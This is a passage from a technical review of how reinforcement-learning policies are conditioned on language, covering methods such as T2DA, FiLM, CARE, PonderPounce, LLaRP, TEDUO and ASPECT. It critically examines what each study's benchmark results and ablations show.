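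Such plots can distort distances, so behaviour at unseen speeds is better evidence. Bighashdel and Luck tested their contrastive policy on five speeds left out of training, from 0.225 to 2.025 m/s, and the robot ran close to the instructed speed each time. When told to run at 3.5 m/s, it reached only about 3 m/s. They attribute this to the robot's physical limits, but they drew the training tasks from a grid whose highest target was 3.0 m/s, so the policy may never have learned to run faster.

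T2DA trains its text encoder with LoRA, which for CLIP means adjusting less than 1% of the weights. Full fine-tuning gave nearly identical returns. The last stage freezes the text encoder and trains a policy, π(a | s, ψ(l)), on the recorded behaviour. One version, T2DA-T, uses a decision transformer, which predicts the next action from recent states and actions and the remaining target return. The other, T2DA-D, uses a diffusion model, which refines random noise into a short plan. Both versions can attempt a new task given only a sentence describing it.

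Zhang and colleagues got higher returns on Meta-World by training in separate stages. The return fell from 1,274.5 to 1,008 when they trained the trajectory encoder and the alignment together, and to 817.3 when they also trained the policy at the same time.

### Returns on unseen tasks

Zhang and colleagues tested T2DA on four benchmarks. In Point-Robot, a point moves to given coordinates. Cheetah-Vel sets a target speed, and Ant-Dir sets a target direction. Each of these three has 45 training tasks and 5 test tasks. Meta-World has 18 training tasks, and the paper reports four test tasks in one place but lists six in another.

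Two of the five baselines, BC-Z and BAKU, also condition on language. The other three (CSRO, UNICORN and Algorithm Distillation) get no task description and must infer the task from their experience during the test. The table shows average returns over five random seeds, after training on recordings of mixed quality. Higher is better, and returns are comparable only within a row.

| Benchmark | T2DA-T | T2DA-D | BC-Z | BAKU | CSRO | UNICORN | Algorithm Distillation |
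|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Robot | −7.2 | −8.4 | −15.5 | −16.4 | −13.7 | −11.4 | −15.8 |
| Cheetah-Vel | −70.3 | −60.4 | −107.4 | −104.5 | −92.6 | −94.1 | −107.6 |
| Ant-Dir | 970.3 | 570.6 | 700.0 | 786.9 | 317.1 | 407.3 | 268.9 |
| Meta-World | 1,274.5 | 1,376.4 | 1,053.8 | 1,187.6 | 1,005.2 | 754.6 | 921.0 |

The cheetah loses one point per step for each m/s of error in its speed, plus a small penalty for effort. T2DA-D's return of −60.4 over 200 steps therefore means its speed was off by at most 0.3 m/s on average, including while it accelerated.

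T2DA-T beat every baseline on all four benchmarks. T2DA-D did so on three, but on Ant-Dir it did worse than both BC-Z and BAKU. Evidently, aligned text vectors do not make up for a policy less suited to the task. The version of BC-Z that Zhang and colleagues adapted for these tests also pulls text and trajectory vectors together, though it doesn't push mismatched pairs apart, so the comparison with BC-Z is not between alignment and no alignment.

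Another research group later reran T2DA-T in *Decision Transformer with Task-Aware Representations for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning*. It again beat BC-Z and BAKU on all four benchmarks, with returns of 955.0 on Ant-Dir and 1,103.5 on Meta-World. On Cheetah-Vel, its return of −90.7 was not far above the −99.7 of Meta-DT, a method that doesn't use language. Language may help less there because the agent can infer from each reward roughly how far its speed is from the target, so it can identify the task after a few steps.

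### Does the gain come from pretrained knowledge?

Zhang and colleagues also removed parts of T2DA one at a time. On Ant-Dir, the full T2DA-T scored 963 in this experiment. Its score fell to 891 without the separate training of the trajectory encoder, to 792 without any alignment, and to 243 without text. T2DA-D fell from 568 to 544, 514 and 135 with the same removals, respectively.

T2DA-T therefore gains about 170 points from alignment and about 550 from having a description at all. Zhang and colleagues interpret the collapse in performance without text as showing "the necessity of leveraging a wealth of knowledge from natural language".

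In Ant-Dir, the description is the only input that specifies which way to walk, so an agent without it would fail even if the description had only ever contained the angle. The experiment therefore shows that the agent needs to know its task, but not that it needs anything a language model learned in pretraining.

A better comparison would give the policy the angle itself, with no language. Zhang and colleagues did not include one, but Song, Wang and colleagues ran a similar experiment in *A Minimalist Prompt for Zero-Shot Policy Learning*. They trained a decision transformer from scratch and gave it only the task parameter, which was a single number for the cheetah's speed or the Ant's direction, or three coordinates for a target position. They used three random seeds and scored policies on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is the average expert.

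On unseen directions, the policy given the number scored 90, while a policy with no task information scored 38. On unseen speeds, they scored 92 and 49. A third policy, given part of an expert demonstration instead of the number, scored about the same as the first, with 89 on directions and 92 on speeds. So one number is enough for good zero-shot transfer on tasks of this kind.

Song and colleagues also tested the policies on their training tasks. Without task information, the Ant policy scored only 30 on its training directions, no better than on new ones. It lacked the information to choose the right direction even on familiar tasks, so a failure to generalise does not explain its low scores. T2DA probably collapsed without text for the same reason.

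These results can't show whether T2DA's text vectors are better or worse than the raw number, because Song and colleagues trained on expert recordings, while T2DA's main results come from mixed ones. Recording quality matters a great deal: with medium-quality recordings, the cheetah policy given the number scored only 19. A direct test would replace T2DA's text vector with the number and leave everything else unchanged.

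T2DA performed almost identically with CLIP, BERT and T5 as its text encoder, even though these models were trained on different data in different ways. This is another hint that the policy may not depend on rich knowledge of language. If it did, one might expect some difference in performance, such as other studies found when they reworded instructions. All the descriptions in Ant-Dir follow one template, so the encoder has little to do except pass on the angle. Any encoder that does so might work equally well after alignment.

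Pretrained knowledge is more likely to help on Meta-World, where tasks differ in kind and no single number describes them. One test task is "rotate faucet counter-clockwise". The training tasks include "rotate faucet clockwise" and "unlock door by rotating counter-clockwise", and a pretrained encoder might help the policy combine the two. Song and colleagues found that parameters alone were less adequate across varied skills. When one policy learned ten kinds of manipulation, it scored 58 on new targets with the target coordinates and 63 with a demonstration. Adding trained vectors shared by all the tasks raised the score with coordinates to 75, again without a language model.

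Zhang and colleagues report ablation results only for Point-Robot and Ant-Dir, so they do not show what text contributes on Meta-World. The later study that reran T2DA provides closer evidence from its own method, which uses a pretrained language model both to encode the descriptions and to choose actions. Replacing that model with CLIP's text encoder and a small decision transformer trained from scratch lowered the Meta-World return only from 1,292.5 to 1,218.2. Most of the method's performance evidently does not depend on using a pretrained language model to choose actions. Whether it depends on pretraining the text encoder remains untested, because CLIP's encoder was pretrained too. Training a randomly initialized encoder on the same descriptions and trajectories would test this.

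## Feeding the context into the policy

A policy network is a stack of layers that turns an observation into an action. Once the task description is a vector z, z can enter this stack in several ways. Some only add to what the network computes from the observation, while others change how the network processes the observation.

### Concatenation

Concatenation joins z to the state vector x and gives both to the policy's first layer. That layer multiplies its input by a matrix of trained weights, so joining the vectors is the same as adding two separate terms:

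W[x ‖ z] + b = W_x x + W_z z + b

For a fixed instruction, W_z z is a constant, so it shifts each of the layer's outputs by an amount that does not depend on what the robot observes. This is why the context could only shift the actions of LANCAR's linear policy. In a deeper network, the shift can switch units on or off, so later layers can react to the same observation differently in different tasks. However, the network has to learn how to do this during training.

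### Scaling and shifting features

FiLM, or feature-wise linear modulation, lets the context multiply the policy's features as well as add to them:

x → γ(z)x + β(z)

Here γ and β are small trained networks that output one scale and one shift for each feature. Suppose an image network has one feature that responds to plates and another that responds to sinks, and both equal 2 when both objects are on the table. For "put the carrot on the plate", γ might output (1.5, 0) and β (0, 0), which turns (2, 2) into (3, 0). The rest of the policy can then move towards the plate, because only the plate feature is still strong.

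Adding the constant (1, −2) would also turn (2, 2) into (3, 0). But if someone removes the plate, the features become (0, 2). FiLM turns them into (0, 0), while adding the constant gives (1, 0), which still weakly signals a plate.

In an image network, FiLM usually applies the same scales and shifts at every position, so the instruction determines which features are emphasized, while their locations come from the image. *FRAM* (2026) describes a robot policy that applies FiLM using a frozen text vector and later concatenates that vector with the image features. *JEPA Dots* uses the form x + γ(z)x + β(z). Both γ and β start at zero, so FiLM leaves the image features unchanged until training adjusts them. FiLM adds 197,632 weights to a network of 16.4 million.

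### Context tokens and cross-attention

Like a language model, a transformer policy updates each token using the others, so the context can be added to the sequence as another token. The tokens that will become actions can use it directly. In *JEPA Dots*, the context tokens combine the instruction with features from each camera image. The success rate on 40 simulated tasks was 74.2% with tokens made from the instruction alone and 81.7% with the image features added.

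Cross-attention keeps the text outside the sequence. An action token produces a query vector q, and each text token i supplies a key k_i and a value v_i. The weight on text token i, and the result passed to the action token, are

w_i = exp(q·k_i / √d) / Σ_j exp(q·k_j / √d)

output = Σ_i w_i v_i

where d is the length of the query. Take the instruction "open middle drawer", and suppose that the scaled products q·k_i / √d are 0, 2 and 1 while the arm is still choosing a handle. The weights are then 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24, so "middle" dominates. Once the gripper holds the handle, the query is different and the products might be 2, 0 and 1. Now "open" has a weight of 0.67 and "middle" only 0.09. The text vectors haven't changed, but the policy uses different parts of them at different moments.

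### Does the choice of operation matter?

*Using Both Demonstrations and Language Instructions to Efficiently Learn Robotic Tasks* compared ways to give a policy one vector for a demonstration and another for an instruction. The test tasks involved objects, colours and shapes that were absent from training. The policy succeeded 7.9% of the time when both vectors were concatenated with the image features, 22.4% when both went through FiLM, and 25.8%, the best result, when the demonstration went through FiLM and the instruction was concatenated. A robot that grasped perfectly but picked its object and container at random would succeed one time in six, so the policy that used only concatenation probably had trouble with more than choosing the target.

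*Evo-World* (2026) reports an even larger gap, with 91.1% success for FiLM, 86.4% for cross-attention and 53.2% for concatenation. But its policy combined its usual features with motion predictions, not text, and the FiLM score is the best recorded for the full model, so it may overstate FiLM's performance.

The most controlled comparison found much smaller differences. In *Freeze, Share, Shrink*, Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2025) tried seven mechanisms on the same transformer, including FiLM, cross-attention and context tokens, and all scored between 56% and 64%. They trained a separate policy for each task, so the context was the camera images and the robot's state, and they used only one random seed. In *JEPA Dots*, FiLM raised success from 83.8% to 84.9% in the first experiment, but over three training runs the average was 81.9% both with and without it.

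The mechanism mattered much more when Zhou and colleagues trained the action network on arm movements without any images or tasks, froze it, and then trained only the parts that feed in the context. The success rate fell from 61.3% to 19.8% with cross-attention, but only from 59.5% to 51.8% with FiLM. It did not fall with a variant of FiLM that also normalises the features. Cross-attention forms its queries, keys and values with weights inside the frozen network, and those weights had never adapted to the new context. The parts that compute FiLM's scales and shifts are outside the network, so they can still be trained. This makes FiLM a better choice for adding task context to an action network without retraining it.

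### Choosing among shared modules

A context vector can also determine which parts of a network the policy relies on. *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Context-based Representations* (Sodhani, Zhang and Pineau, 2021) introduced CARE, an early method that does this, for Meta-World. Meta-World tasks such as opening a door, opening a drawer and closing a drawer share objects and skills, so a network could in principle learn separate modules for doors, drawers, opening and closing, and combine the ones that a task needs.

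CARE works as follows:

1. A frozen language model, RoBERTa, turns the task description into 768 numbers, and a small trained network compresses them into z.
2. Several encoders (six, in one version) each turn the state s into a different vector, e_i(s).
3. The method compares each of these vectors with z and converts the results into weights that sum to 1: α_i = softmax(e_i(s)·z).
4. It adds up the weighted vectors, Σ α_i e_i(s), joins the sum to z, and gives the result to the policy.

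The weights depend on the state as well as the description, so the mixture can change during an episode. The table shows average success after two million training steps per task, over ten random seeds. Soft Modularization is an earlier method that routes each task through different parts of a shared network without using a description.

| Method | 10 tasks | 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One shared policy | 0.49 | 0.36 |
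| FiLM | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Soft Modularization | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| CARE without descriptions | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| CARE with a single encoder | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| CARE | 0.84 | 0.54 |
| A separate agent for each task | 0.90 | 0.74 |

CARE's lead over FiLM was statistically significant on the 50-task set but not on the 10-task set, and its lead over Soft Modularization was not significant on either. CARE's benefit was clearest early in training. After 100,000 steps per task on the 50-task set, it had reached 0.40, while the next best method had reached 0.28.

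Sodhani and colleagues also trained on eight tasks and tested on two others, opening a drawer and opening a window. CARE succeeded 30% of the time and FiLM 20%, with standard errors of 7 to 8 points, so the difference is weak evidence that module weighting helps with unseen tasks.

Later work suggests modules may be unnecessary. McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning Enables Parameter Scaling*, observed that specialised multi-task designs usually have more parameters than the baselines they beat. They gave a plain network a one-hot task code and widened its layers until it was about as large as each specialised design. The widened network matched or beat Soft Modularization and two newer modular methods on both the 10-task and 50-task versions of Meta-World. Most of the benefit came from enlarging the critic, the network that estimates future reward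 during training, rather than the policy.

McLean and colleagues did not test CARE, but the same objection applies to its gain over a single encoder, since six encoders have more parameters than one. The objection applies less to the gain from the descriptions, because removing them left the mixture of encoders in place and still lowered performance by 0.10 on both sets of tasks. Only the drop on 50 tasks was statistically significant. CARE is therefore better evidence that language helps than that using language to weight modules helps.

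### Context for a learned world model

Some agents also learn a world model, a network that predicts the next observation and reward from what the agent has seen and done. The agent can then practise on imagined episodes, which require no time on a real robot. *LIMT* feeds the same frozen sentence embedding to the world model, the policy and the critic, so that both predictions and actions can carry over between similar tasks.

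The agent succeeded 52.1% of the time on six simulated robot-arm tasks, such as moving a slider and turning on a light, when tested with a held-out paraphrase of each instruction. When integer task numbers replaced the embeddings in the policy and critic but not in the world model, the success rate fell to 27.2%. Replacing them in the world model too lowered it to 24.0%, so most of the loss came from removing language from the policy and critic.

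An integer is a poor substitute for an embedding, and worse than a one-hot code, because it arbitrarily places task 3 between tasks 2 and 4. The 28-point gap therefore probably overstates what language contributes. An agent that received embeddings but had no world model reached only 23.0%, so embeddings alone were not enough. None of the agents did well at closing the drawer or moving the slider to the right. The slider instructions had overlapping embeddings, which may be another case of text encoders giving too little weight to the words that distinguish opposite actions.

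A world model may not need to receive the instruction. If a robot pushes a drawer, the drawer moves in the same way whether the instruction was to close it or to find a spoon. *JEPA Dots* uses language only to choose actions, not to predict what will happen. When the researchers changed the instruction but kept the images and actions fixed, the predictions did not change at all, while the policy chose different actions. In 50 of 60 scenes, the policy achieved both requested goals. LIMT's world model has more reason to receive the instruction because it also predicts rewards, which depend on the task.

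*Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes Newt, which applies the idea on a much larger scale by training one language-conditioned world model on hundreds of tasks. LIMT uses its world model only in training, but Newt also plans with it, predicting the results of candidate action sequences before it acts. *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) puts modules inside the world model and reports 74.5% success on Meta-World from camera images alone. It also reports better results with more modules, though these add parameters.

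### A slow model and a fast policy

A fixed instruction needs encoding only once, but a large model that also processes the scene has to run again whenever the scene changes. If it must finish before each action, its delay adds to the policy's own. In a two-speed design, the large model updates the context occasionally, while a smaller policy keeps acting on the latest version and fresh observations. This suits inputs that change at different rates. Vanjani, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *DAM-VLA* that the instruction stays the same for a whole episode, while some sensor readings change hundreds of times a second. *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (2026) gives 5 to 10 updates per second as typical for the slow model, and finds that the design's benefit depends heavily on the hardware and network delays.

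The context is always somewhat out of date when the policy reads it, so the policy has to learn to use old context. Dey, Van Gool and Paudel (2026) train for this in *Asynchronous Robot Policies* by pairing the current image with context computed from an earlier frame of the same demonstration, and by giving the policy the age of that context. They report that the large model can then run a tenth as often as normal without a significant loss in performance. Average success on LIBERO rose from 84.8% with a one-billion-parameter language model to 89.3% with eight billion parameters, but was 89.1% with 14 billion.

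### PonderPounce: context as memory

*PONDERPOUNCE* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2026) uses the slow model as a memory of what has happened. This model, Ponder, is a nine-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5, pretrained on images and text. Its input contains the instruction, any demonstrations and all the images so far. At each update it produces one vector, which the researchers call cognition. The smaller action model, Pounce, has 3.6 billion parameters. It receives this vector and the vector's age as extra tokens, together with the instruction and the current image. On a fast graphics processor, a typical Ponder update takes 78 milliseconds and a Pounce call takes 25.

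The system was tested on RoboMME, a set of 16 simulated tasks that require memory. In one task, pressing a button briefly highlights certain cubes, and the robot has to pick up those cubes after the highlighting disappears. A policy that receives only the current image has no information about which cubes were highlighted.

| Version | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| 9B model, full history | 60.8 |
| 9B model, passing subgoals as text instead of a vector | 60.0 |
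| 0.8B model, full history | 54.1 |
| 9B model, trained without any text targets | 28.0 |
| 9B model, current observation only | 26.2 |
| Action model alone, no history | 17.9 |
| 9B model from random initialisation, full history | 0.0 |

The drop from 60.8% to 26.2% shows that the history matters. Choi and colleagues trained the second version separately with the same model, data and text targets, and still gave it the instruction and any demonstrations. They removed the earlier images together with the text and vectors that Ponder had produced from them, so the result doesn't show which of these was most useful. The 6.7-point gap between the 9B and 0.8B models is less certain because each score comes from a single trained system.

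Choi and colleagues attribute the score of zero to their training recipe and caution that it is not a comparison under matched optimisation. The recipe makes 4,320 small updates using 1,587 episodes, which may be enough to adapt a pretrained model but is very little for training nine billion parameters from scratch. The action model did better without any large model, so vectors from a poorly trained one may have disrupted it. The result therefore shows that this recipe needs a pretrained model, but not how much of the final performance comes from knowledge gained in pretraining. It also cannot isolate the effect of language knowledge, because the pretraining included images.

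The vector also had to be recent. When Pounce received a new one only at the start of each subgoal, success fell to 22.4%. When the researchers also mislabelled the old vectors as fresh, success fell to 1.8%. These results differ sharply from the tenfold reduction that Dey and colleagues achieved, probably because their policy trained on a wide range of delays and their tasks relied less on memory. Training Ponder and Pounce with longer intervals between updates made Pounce's predictions less sensitive to old vectors but worse with fresh ones.

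PonderPounce's results provide little evidence about running the two models at very different speeds. In the RoboMME tests, both ran once per second, with each call to Pounce producing a full second of movement. They also ran at that rate on a real robot, though without waiting for each other. PonderPounce averaged 61.0% success over four real-robot tasks, compared with 40.7% for a system with purpose-built memory.

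### Cost, updates and training

The designs differ in how much they compute at each step and in how the context can change during an episode.

| Design | Extra computation at each step | How the context can change |
|---|---|---|
| Concatenation | Almost none; W_z z can be stored | Only with a new z |
| FiLM | One multiplication and one addition per feature | Only with a new z |
| Context token or cross-attention | Attention to the context in each layer | The policy can draw on different parts of it at each step |
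| Module weighting | Running every encoder | The weights can change with the state |
| Two-speed design | None from the large model between updates | With each update from the large model |

When the language model is frozen, training on the agent's action errors can change the text representation only by adjusting the projection and the layers after it. CARE restricts this further by letting training update z through the copy passed to the policy but not through the module weights. PonderPounce trains both models together, and the action errors reach the large model through the cognition vector.

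Passing words between the two models would cut off that route, because choosing a word is a discrete step that errors cannot ordinarily pass back through. Yet the version that passed subgoals as text had almost as high a success rate, at 60.0%. When Choi and colleagues kept the vector but removed all the text targets, so that Ponder learned only from action errors, the success rate was 28.0%. On these tasks, the large model evidently learned far more from explicit training on what to notice and do next than from action errors.

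## Evidence on tasks the agent was not trained on

Most of the experiments so far tested policies on tasks they had trained on, with new wordings or layouts, or on tasks that differed from the training tasks only by a number. Tasks that differ in kind are a harder test, because the policy has to relate the new description to movements it has already learned. For example, a policy trained to push a mug and sweep a puck would have to relate a description of closing a box to those movements. T2DA's Meta-World tests included such tasks but had no version without text for comparison, so they do not show whether the descriptions helped.

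### A description and one trajectory

*LLM-Driven Policy Diffusion* (Zhang and Guo, 2025) reports a more direct test. Its method, LLMDPD, learns offline from recordings of several tasks and then attempts a new task without further training. The policy receives a written description of the task and one recorded trajectory from it.

The description is a short structured text that lists the task's name, objective and constraints. A frozen Llama 3 model and a small trained projection turn it into a single vector, z_text. A transformer trained jointly with the policy compresses the trajectory into a second vector, z_τ. The trajectory contains states and actions but no rewards.

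The policy is a diffusion model that produces one action at a time. In training, the method mixes a recorded action a with random noise ε and trains a network, ε_θ, to work out what the noise was:

L_d = ‖ε − ε_θ(√ᾱ_k a + √(1 − ᾱ_k) ε, s, z_text, z_τ, k)‖²

Here k is the number of noising steps, and ᾱ_k sets how much of the original action remains after them. To choose an action, the policy starts from pure noise and removes the noise it predicts, step by step, until only an action is left. Both context vectors are inputs to every step, so the policy can choose different actions for the same state in different tasks.

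With this loss alone, the policy would imitate the recordings, including the poor ones. Zhang and Guo therefore also train a critic, Q(s, a), and minimise

L = L_d − λ Q(s, a⁰)

where a⁰ is the policy's own action and λ sets how much the critic's estimate counts. In the published equations, the critic receives neither context vector. It has to give a single estimate for any state that two tasks share, so only the policy can use the description.

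Zhang and Guo trained their agent on three Meta-World tasks: sweeping a puck into a hole, pushing a mug towards a coffee machine, and lifting a nut off a peg. They also describe the benchmark's usual division into 45 training and 5 test tasks, but say they trained their agent on these three. They tested it on three other tasks, with 500 episodes per task and three training runs. The table shows success rates in percent.

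| Version | Closing a box | Inserting the hand | Picking from a bin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text and trajectory | 75.2 | 78.7 | 74.7 |
| The same, with a smaller language model | 72.2 | 76.6 | 71.8 |
| Text only | 72.0 | 75.4 | 70.1 |
| Trajectory only | 70.1 | 72.2 | 64.6 |
| Neither | 67.3 | 69.3 | 61.5 |
| Best competing method | 73.1 | 70.9 | 72.2 |

Adding the text to the trajectory raised success by 5 to 10 points. Adding the text without the trajectory raised it by 5 to 9 points, and adding the trajectory alone raised it by only about 3. But the policy with no task context still achieved 87% of the full model's average success, so most of LLMDPD's success on these tasks does not depend on task context.

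Even the gain from text is uncertain. The standard deviations for LLMDPD's versions range from about 4 to 11 points, so each of the three gains has a standard error of roughly 5.5 to 7 points, and none is clearly different from zero on its own. All three gains are positive, but the tasks probably share the same three trained policies and so are not independent tests.

The lead over the best competitor on each task is also small, at 2.1, 7.8 and 2.5 points. Zhang and Guo's discussion makes the results look better because it assigns the last two figures to the wrong tasks, and for the bin task it reports a lead of 18.9 points over a method that was not the best competitor. The strongest competitor on two of the tasks was S4RL, which trains on altered copies of the recorded states. Nothing in the paper suggests that S4RL received a description or a trajectory.

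The full method also needs a trajectory from an agent already trained with reinforcement learning, which a new task would not normally have, so the text-only version is the fairer test of what a description can do. That agent's success rates on the test tasks were only 23% to 42%. If Zhang and Guo did not select successful attempts, some trajectories may have shown failures, which would help explain why adding trajectories made so little difference.

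It is also unclear whether the meaning of the text mattered. The policy was trained on only three descriptions, each encoded as a vector of thousands of numbers before the projection. Three examples are far too few to learn how actions should change with the description. At best, a new description could indicate that the task resembles one of the three training tasks.

The descriptions may instead have helped during training, by keeping the recordings of the three tasks apart. Without them, a policy has to blend behaviours from different tasks, and skills learned without that blending could transfer better whatever description the policy receives later. Three random vectors, one per task, would separate the recordings just as well, but Zhang and Guo did not test random vectors, one-hot codes or wrong descriptions. The smaller language model's scores were 2 to 3 points lower, which is well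 within the variation between runs, though Zhang and Guo attribute the difference to the model having less knowledge.

LLMDPD also scored well on D4RL, a collection of recordings of simulated walking and running robots, averaging 88.5 against 86.8 for the next best method. These tests used the same three robots and tasks as training, so they show how well the policy performs in unfamiliar states but not on unseen tasks.

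### What was new in LLaRP's 1,000 test tasks

A policy trained on only three tasks has little chance to learn how words relate to actions. An earlier study, *Large Language Models as Generalizable Policies for Embodied Tasks* (Szot, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2023), used 150,000 training instructions, all about finding and moving household objects in simulated homes.

LLaRP puts a frozen language model, LLaMA-7B, inside the policy instead of taking a single vector from it. The model reads the instruction's tokens, followed by one vector for each camera image so far. A small network then converts the model's output into probabilities over 70 skills, such as picking up an apple or going to the fridge. Reinforcement learning trains only this network and the projection that turns images into vectors. The simulator carries out each chosen skill instantly, so the tests measure the policy's decisions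 but not its control of movement.

LLaRP succeeded 42% of the time on 1,000 new instructions in new homes. The best baseline, a recurrent policy that received the instruction as one vector from another pretrained model, Flan-T5, succeeded 25% of the time. GPT-3.5, which planned from the instruction without images or further training, reached 22%, and a version of LLaRP whose language network was not pretrained reached 17%. The language models are several generations old, so the overall scores are mainly of historical interest, but the breakdown by kind of novelty is still useful.

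| What was new | LLaRP (%) | Single text vector (%) | No language pretraining (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (training instructions) | 99 | 98 | 90 |
| The home | 96 | 95 | 90 |
| Word order and verbs | 92 | 85 | 59 |
| An irrelevant sentence | 32 | 5 | 13 |
| Object described by its appearance | 26 | 6 | 3 |
| Object implied by a situation | 34 | 15 | 4 |
| Place described by its position | 8 | 4 | 3 |
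| Object in a simple request | 95 | 83 | 58 |
| Three objects to move, not one or two | 47 | 19 | 15 |
| An "if" condition | 39 | 10 | 1 |
| "All" objects of one kind | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Szot and colleagues describe all 1,000 as unseen tasks, but in five of the nine groups of new instructions, from word order to position, only the wording was new and the goal had appeared in training. The instructions in these five groups are held-out paraphrases by the usual distinction, although some are difficult. LLaRP averaged 38% on them and 45% on the four groups that required new behaviour.

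The second average covers a very wide range of results. LLaRP's 95% on new objects required less generalization than it suggests, because the researchers removed those objects only from simple one-object requests. The policy has a separate output for each skill and could hardly have learned to choose "pick up the orange" if that skill had never been useful in training. The objects therefore presumably appeared in other kinds of training instruction, making the test a new combination of familiar parts. At the other extreme, no trained policy ever moved all the objects of a kind, since training instructions had always specified how many to find.

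LLaRP also had trouble understanding instructions when the wording changed but the task did not. It succeeded only 32% of the time when a request about an apple included an extra sentence such as "There is a pear on the counter." When requests described objects by their appearance, LLaRP succeeded 26% of the time and GPT-3.5 succeeded 24% of the time without any visual input, so LLaRP's training added little on those requests.

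The version of LLaRP without pretraining offers some of the best evidence that knowledge from text helps with new tasks. It learned the training instructions fairly well but almost never succeeded on instructions that contained a condition, where LLaRP reached 39%. But pretraining wasn't the only difference between the two. The version without it had two billion parameters instead of seven, learned all of them from scratch, and needed about ten times as much experience to converge.

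Pretraining also helped LLaRP on Atari video games, which have no instructions. The pretrained version scored higher than the version trained from scratch on 43 of 55 games, and its average score was three to four times as high. The pretrained weights made reinforcement learning easier even without language, which may also explain part of the gap on household tasks, rather than a better understanding of instructions explaining all of it.

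The policy with a single text vector also used a pretrained model and learned the training instructions equally well, so pretraining cannot explain LLaRP's lead over it. Szot and colleagues attribute the lead to LLaRP using its language model to produce decisions, not just to summarise the instruction. That is plausible for conditional instructions, where the policy has to check a fact about the scene and then return to the relevant half of the sentence. But the two policies also differed in their language models and types of memory. LLaRP still led, 28% to 12%, in a harder version of the benchmark where an invalid choice ended the episode.

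### New goals in familiar and unfamiliar places

LLaRP was tested on new instructions only in homes that were also new to it. Pouplin, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *The Synergy of LLMs & RL Unlocks Offline Learning*, varied goals and environments separately. They observe that most studies of language-conditioned policies test only synonyms of trained commands. One of the few exceptions they list is the 2022 work on the robot system BC-Z, an early test on instructions for new tasks. BC-Z later served as a baseline for T2DA.

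Their method, TEDUO, starts with 800,000 recorded steps that carry no rewards or task labels. The main experiments use BabyAI, a grid world in which an agent moves between nine rooms to find, pick up or rearrange coloured objects. TEDUO has three stages:

1. A language model simplifies each state for a given goal, for instance by treating irrelevant objects as walls. It also judges which states achieve which goals. Small networks learn to reproduce these judgements, which saves calls to the large model.
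2. Reinforcement learning finds a separate policy for each of about 500 training goals, using the labelled recordings.
3. Pouplin and colleagues fine-tune Llama-3-8B on the action sequences that these policies produce. The fine-tuned model is then the policy for every goal, including new ones.

They compared it with a much smaller network that learned from the same policies but had no language pretraining.

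| Environment | Goals | TEDUO (%) | Network without pretraining (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Familiar | 65 | 69 |
| New | Familiar | 53 | 45 |
| Familiar | New | 55 | 15 |
| New | New | 45 | 16 |

The smaller network did slightly better than TEDUO on the tasks it had trained on, so it was not simply a weak learner. In familiar environments, its score fell by 54 points on new goals, while TEDUO's fell by only 10. Pretraining alone was not enough, since Llama-3-8B succeeded only 17% of the time without fine-tuning. The model evidently had to learn how the grid world works before its knowledge of language became useful.

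It is hard to attribute the whole difference to pretrained knowledge. GPT-4 paraphrased the commands for the new goals, so the test combined new goals with new wordings. A network that learned its vocabulary from the training commands cannot recognise synonyms that were absent from them, and it might have done much better on new goals in familiar words. Network size may also explain part of the difference, because the experiment did not include an eight-billion-parameter network trained from scratch.

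The third complication is that the simplified states can mark the object to pick up and the place to put it, so a language model may have largely interpreted a new goal before the policy received anything. Pouplin and colleagues report how removing the simplification affects the single-goal policies from the second stage, but that comparison cannot show how the simplification affects policies given new goals.

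Another experiment tested whether TEDUO could combine skills. One version learned to pick up a box in the open and succeeded 99% of the time. Another learned to open doors and succeeded 81% of the time. Neither version ever fetched a box from behind a door, but a version trained on both skills did so in 60% of attempts. This is good evidence that TEDUO combined learned behaviours in a new way. It does not show that the combination required a pretrained model, because the test included no comparison network.

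Success on new goals rose from 33% with 266 training goals to 36% with 372 and 45% with 534. Computation also rose almost threefold, so the number of goals may not be the only cause. TEDUO also transferred to new instructions in a simulated online shop, where it scored 44.4 out of 100 on them and 52.1 on those it was trained on.

### Describing a new task as an old one

All of these policies have to interpret language themselves. *ASPECT* (Palattuparambil, Karimpanal and Rana, 2026) instead uses a policy with no language input. It leaves that policy unchanged and uses a language model to make the new task look like one the policy already knows.

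Suppose an agent has learned to pick up a blue box and avoid a green ball, and the new task is to pick up a yellow toy duck. At each step, ASPECT first obtains a caption of the scene, which might say that a yellow duck is on the left. A language model receives the caption and descriptions of the old and new tasks, then replaces "yellow duckie" with "blue box" and leaves every position unchanged. An image generator redraws the scene from the new caption and a code that records the layout of the real image. Given the redrawn image, the old policy moves to the blue box on the left and picks it up, so in the real scene the agent picks up the duck.

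The layout code must not reveal what the objects are, or the generator could draw the duck again regardless of the new caption. Palattuparambil and colleagues therefore train a second network to recover the caption from the code, and train the encoder to prevent this.

The table shows how many of ten attempts ended with the correct object, averaged over five random seeds. In the last row, the agent had to lift fragile objects without breaking them.

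| Test | Old policy | ASPECT | Old policy, fully retrained on the new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D room, new object | 2.8 | 8.4 | 10.0 |
| 3D room, new object and surfaces | 3.2 | 8.8 | 9.2 |
| 3D room, new object, old target now wrong | 2.8 | 8.4 | 9.8 |
| 2D grid, new object | 0.0 | 9.4 | 9.6 |
| 2D grid, new object, old target now wrong | 0.0 | 9.0 | 9.8 |
| Fragile objects, weights swapped | 2.8 | 9.6 | 9.8 |

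The most informative tests are those in which the agent had to avoid its old target. In the 3D room, the old policy still picked up the blue box in 8.2 of ten attempts. With ASPECT, which redrew the box as a green ball, that number fell to 0.2. The rewritten text therefore determined what the agent did, which LLMDPD's experiments do not establish for its own text.

The tasks are new only in a narrow sense. Palattuparambil and colleagues call two tasks analogous if renaming the objects in one turns it into the other without changing the rewards or the effects of any action. The agent can then succeed by applying movements it already knows to a new object. Rewriting would not help it close a box if it had only learned to pick things up.

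They also prove a limit on how much reward imperfect redrawing can cost. If every redrawn state lies within a distance ε of the ideal one, the loss in expected return is at most

2 L Q_max ε / (1 − γ)

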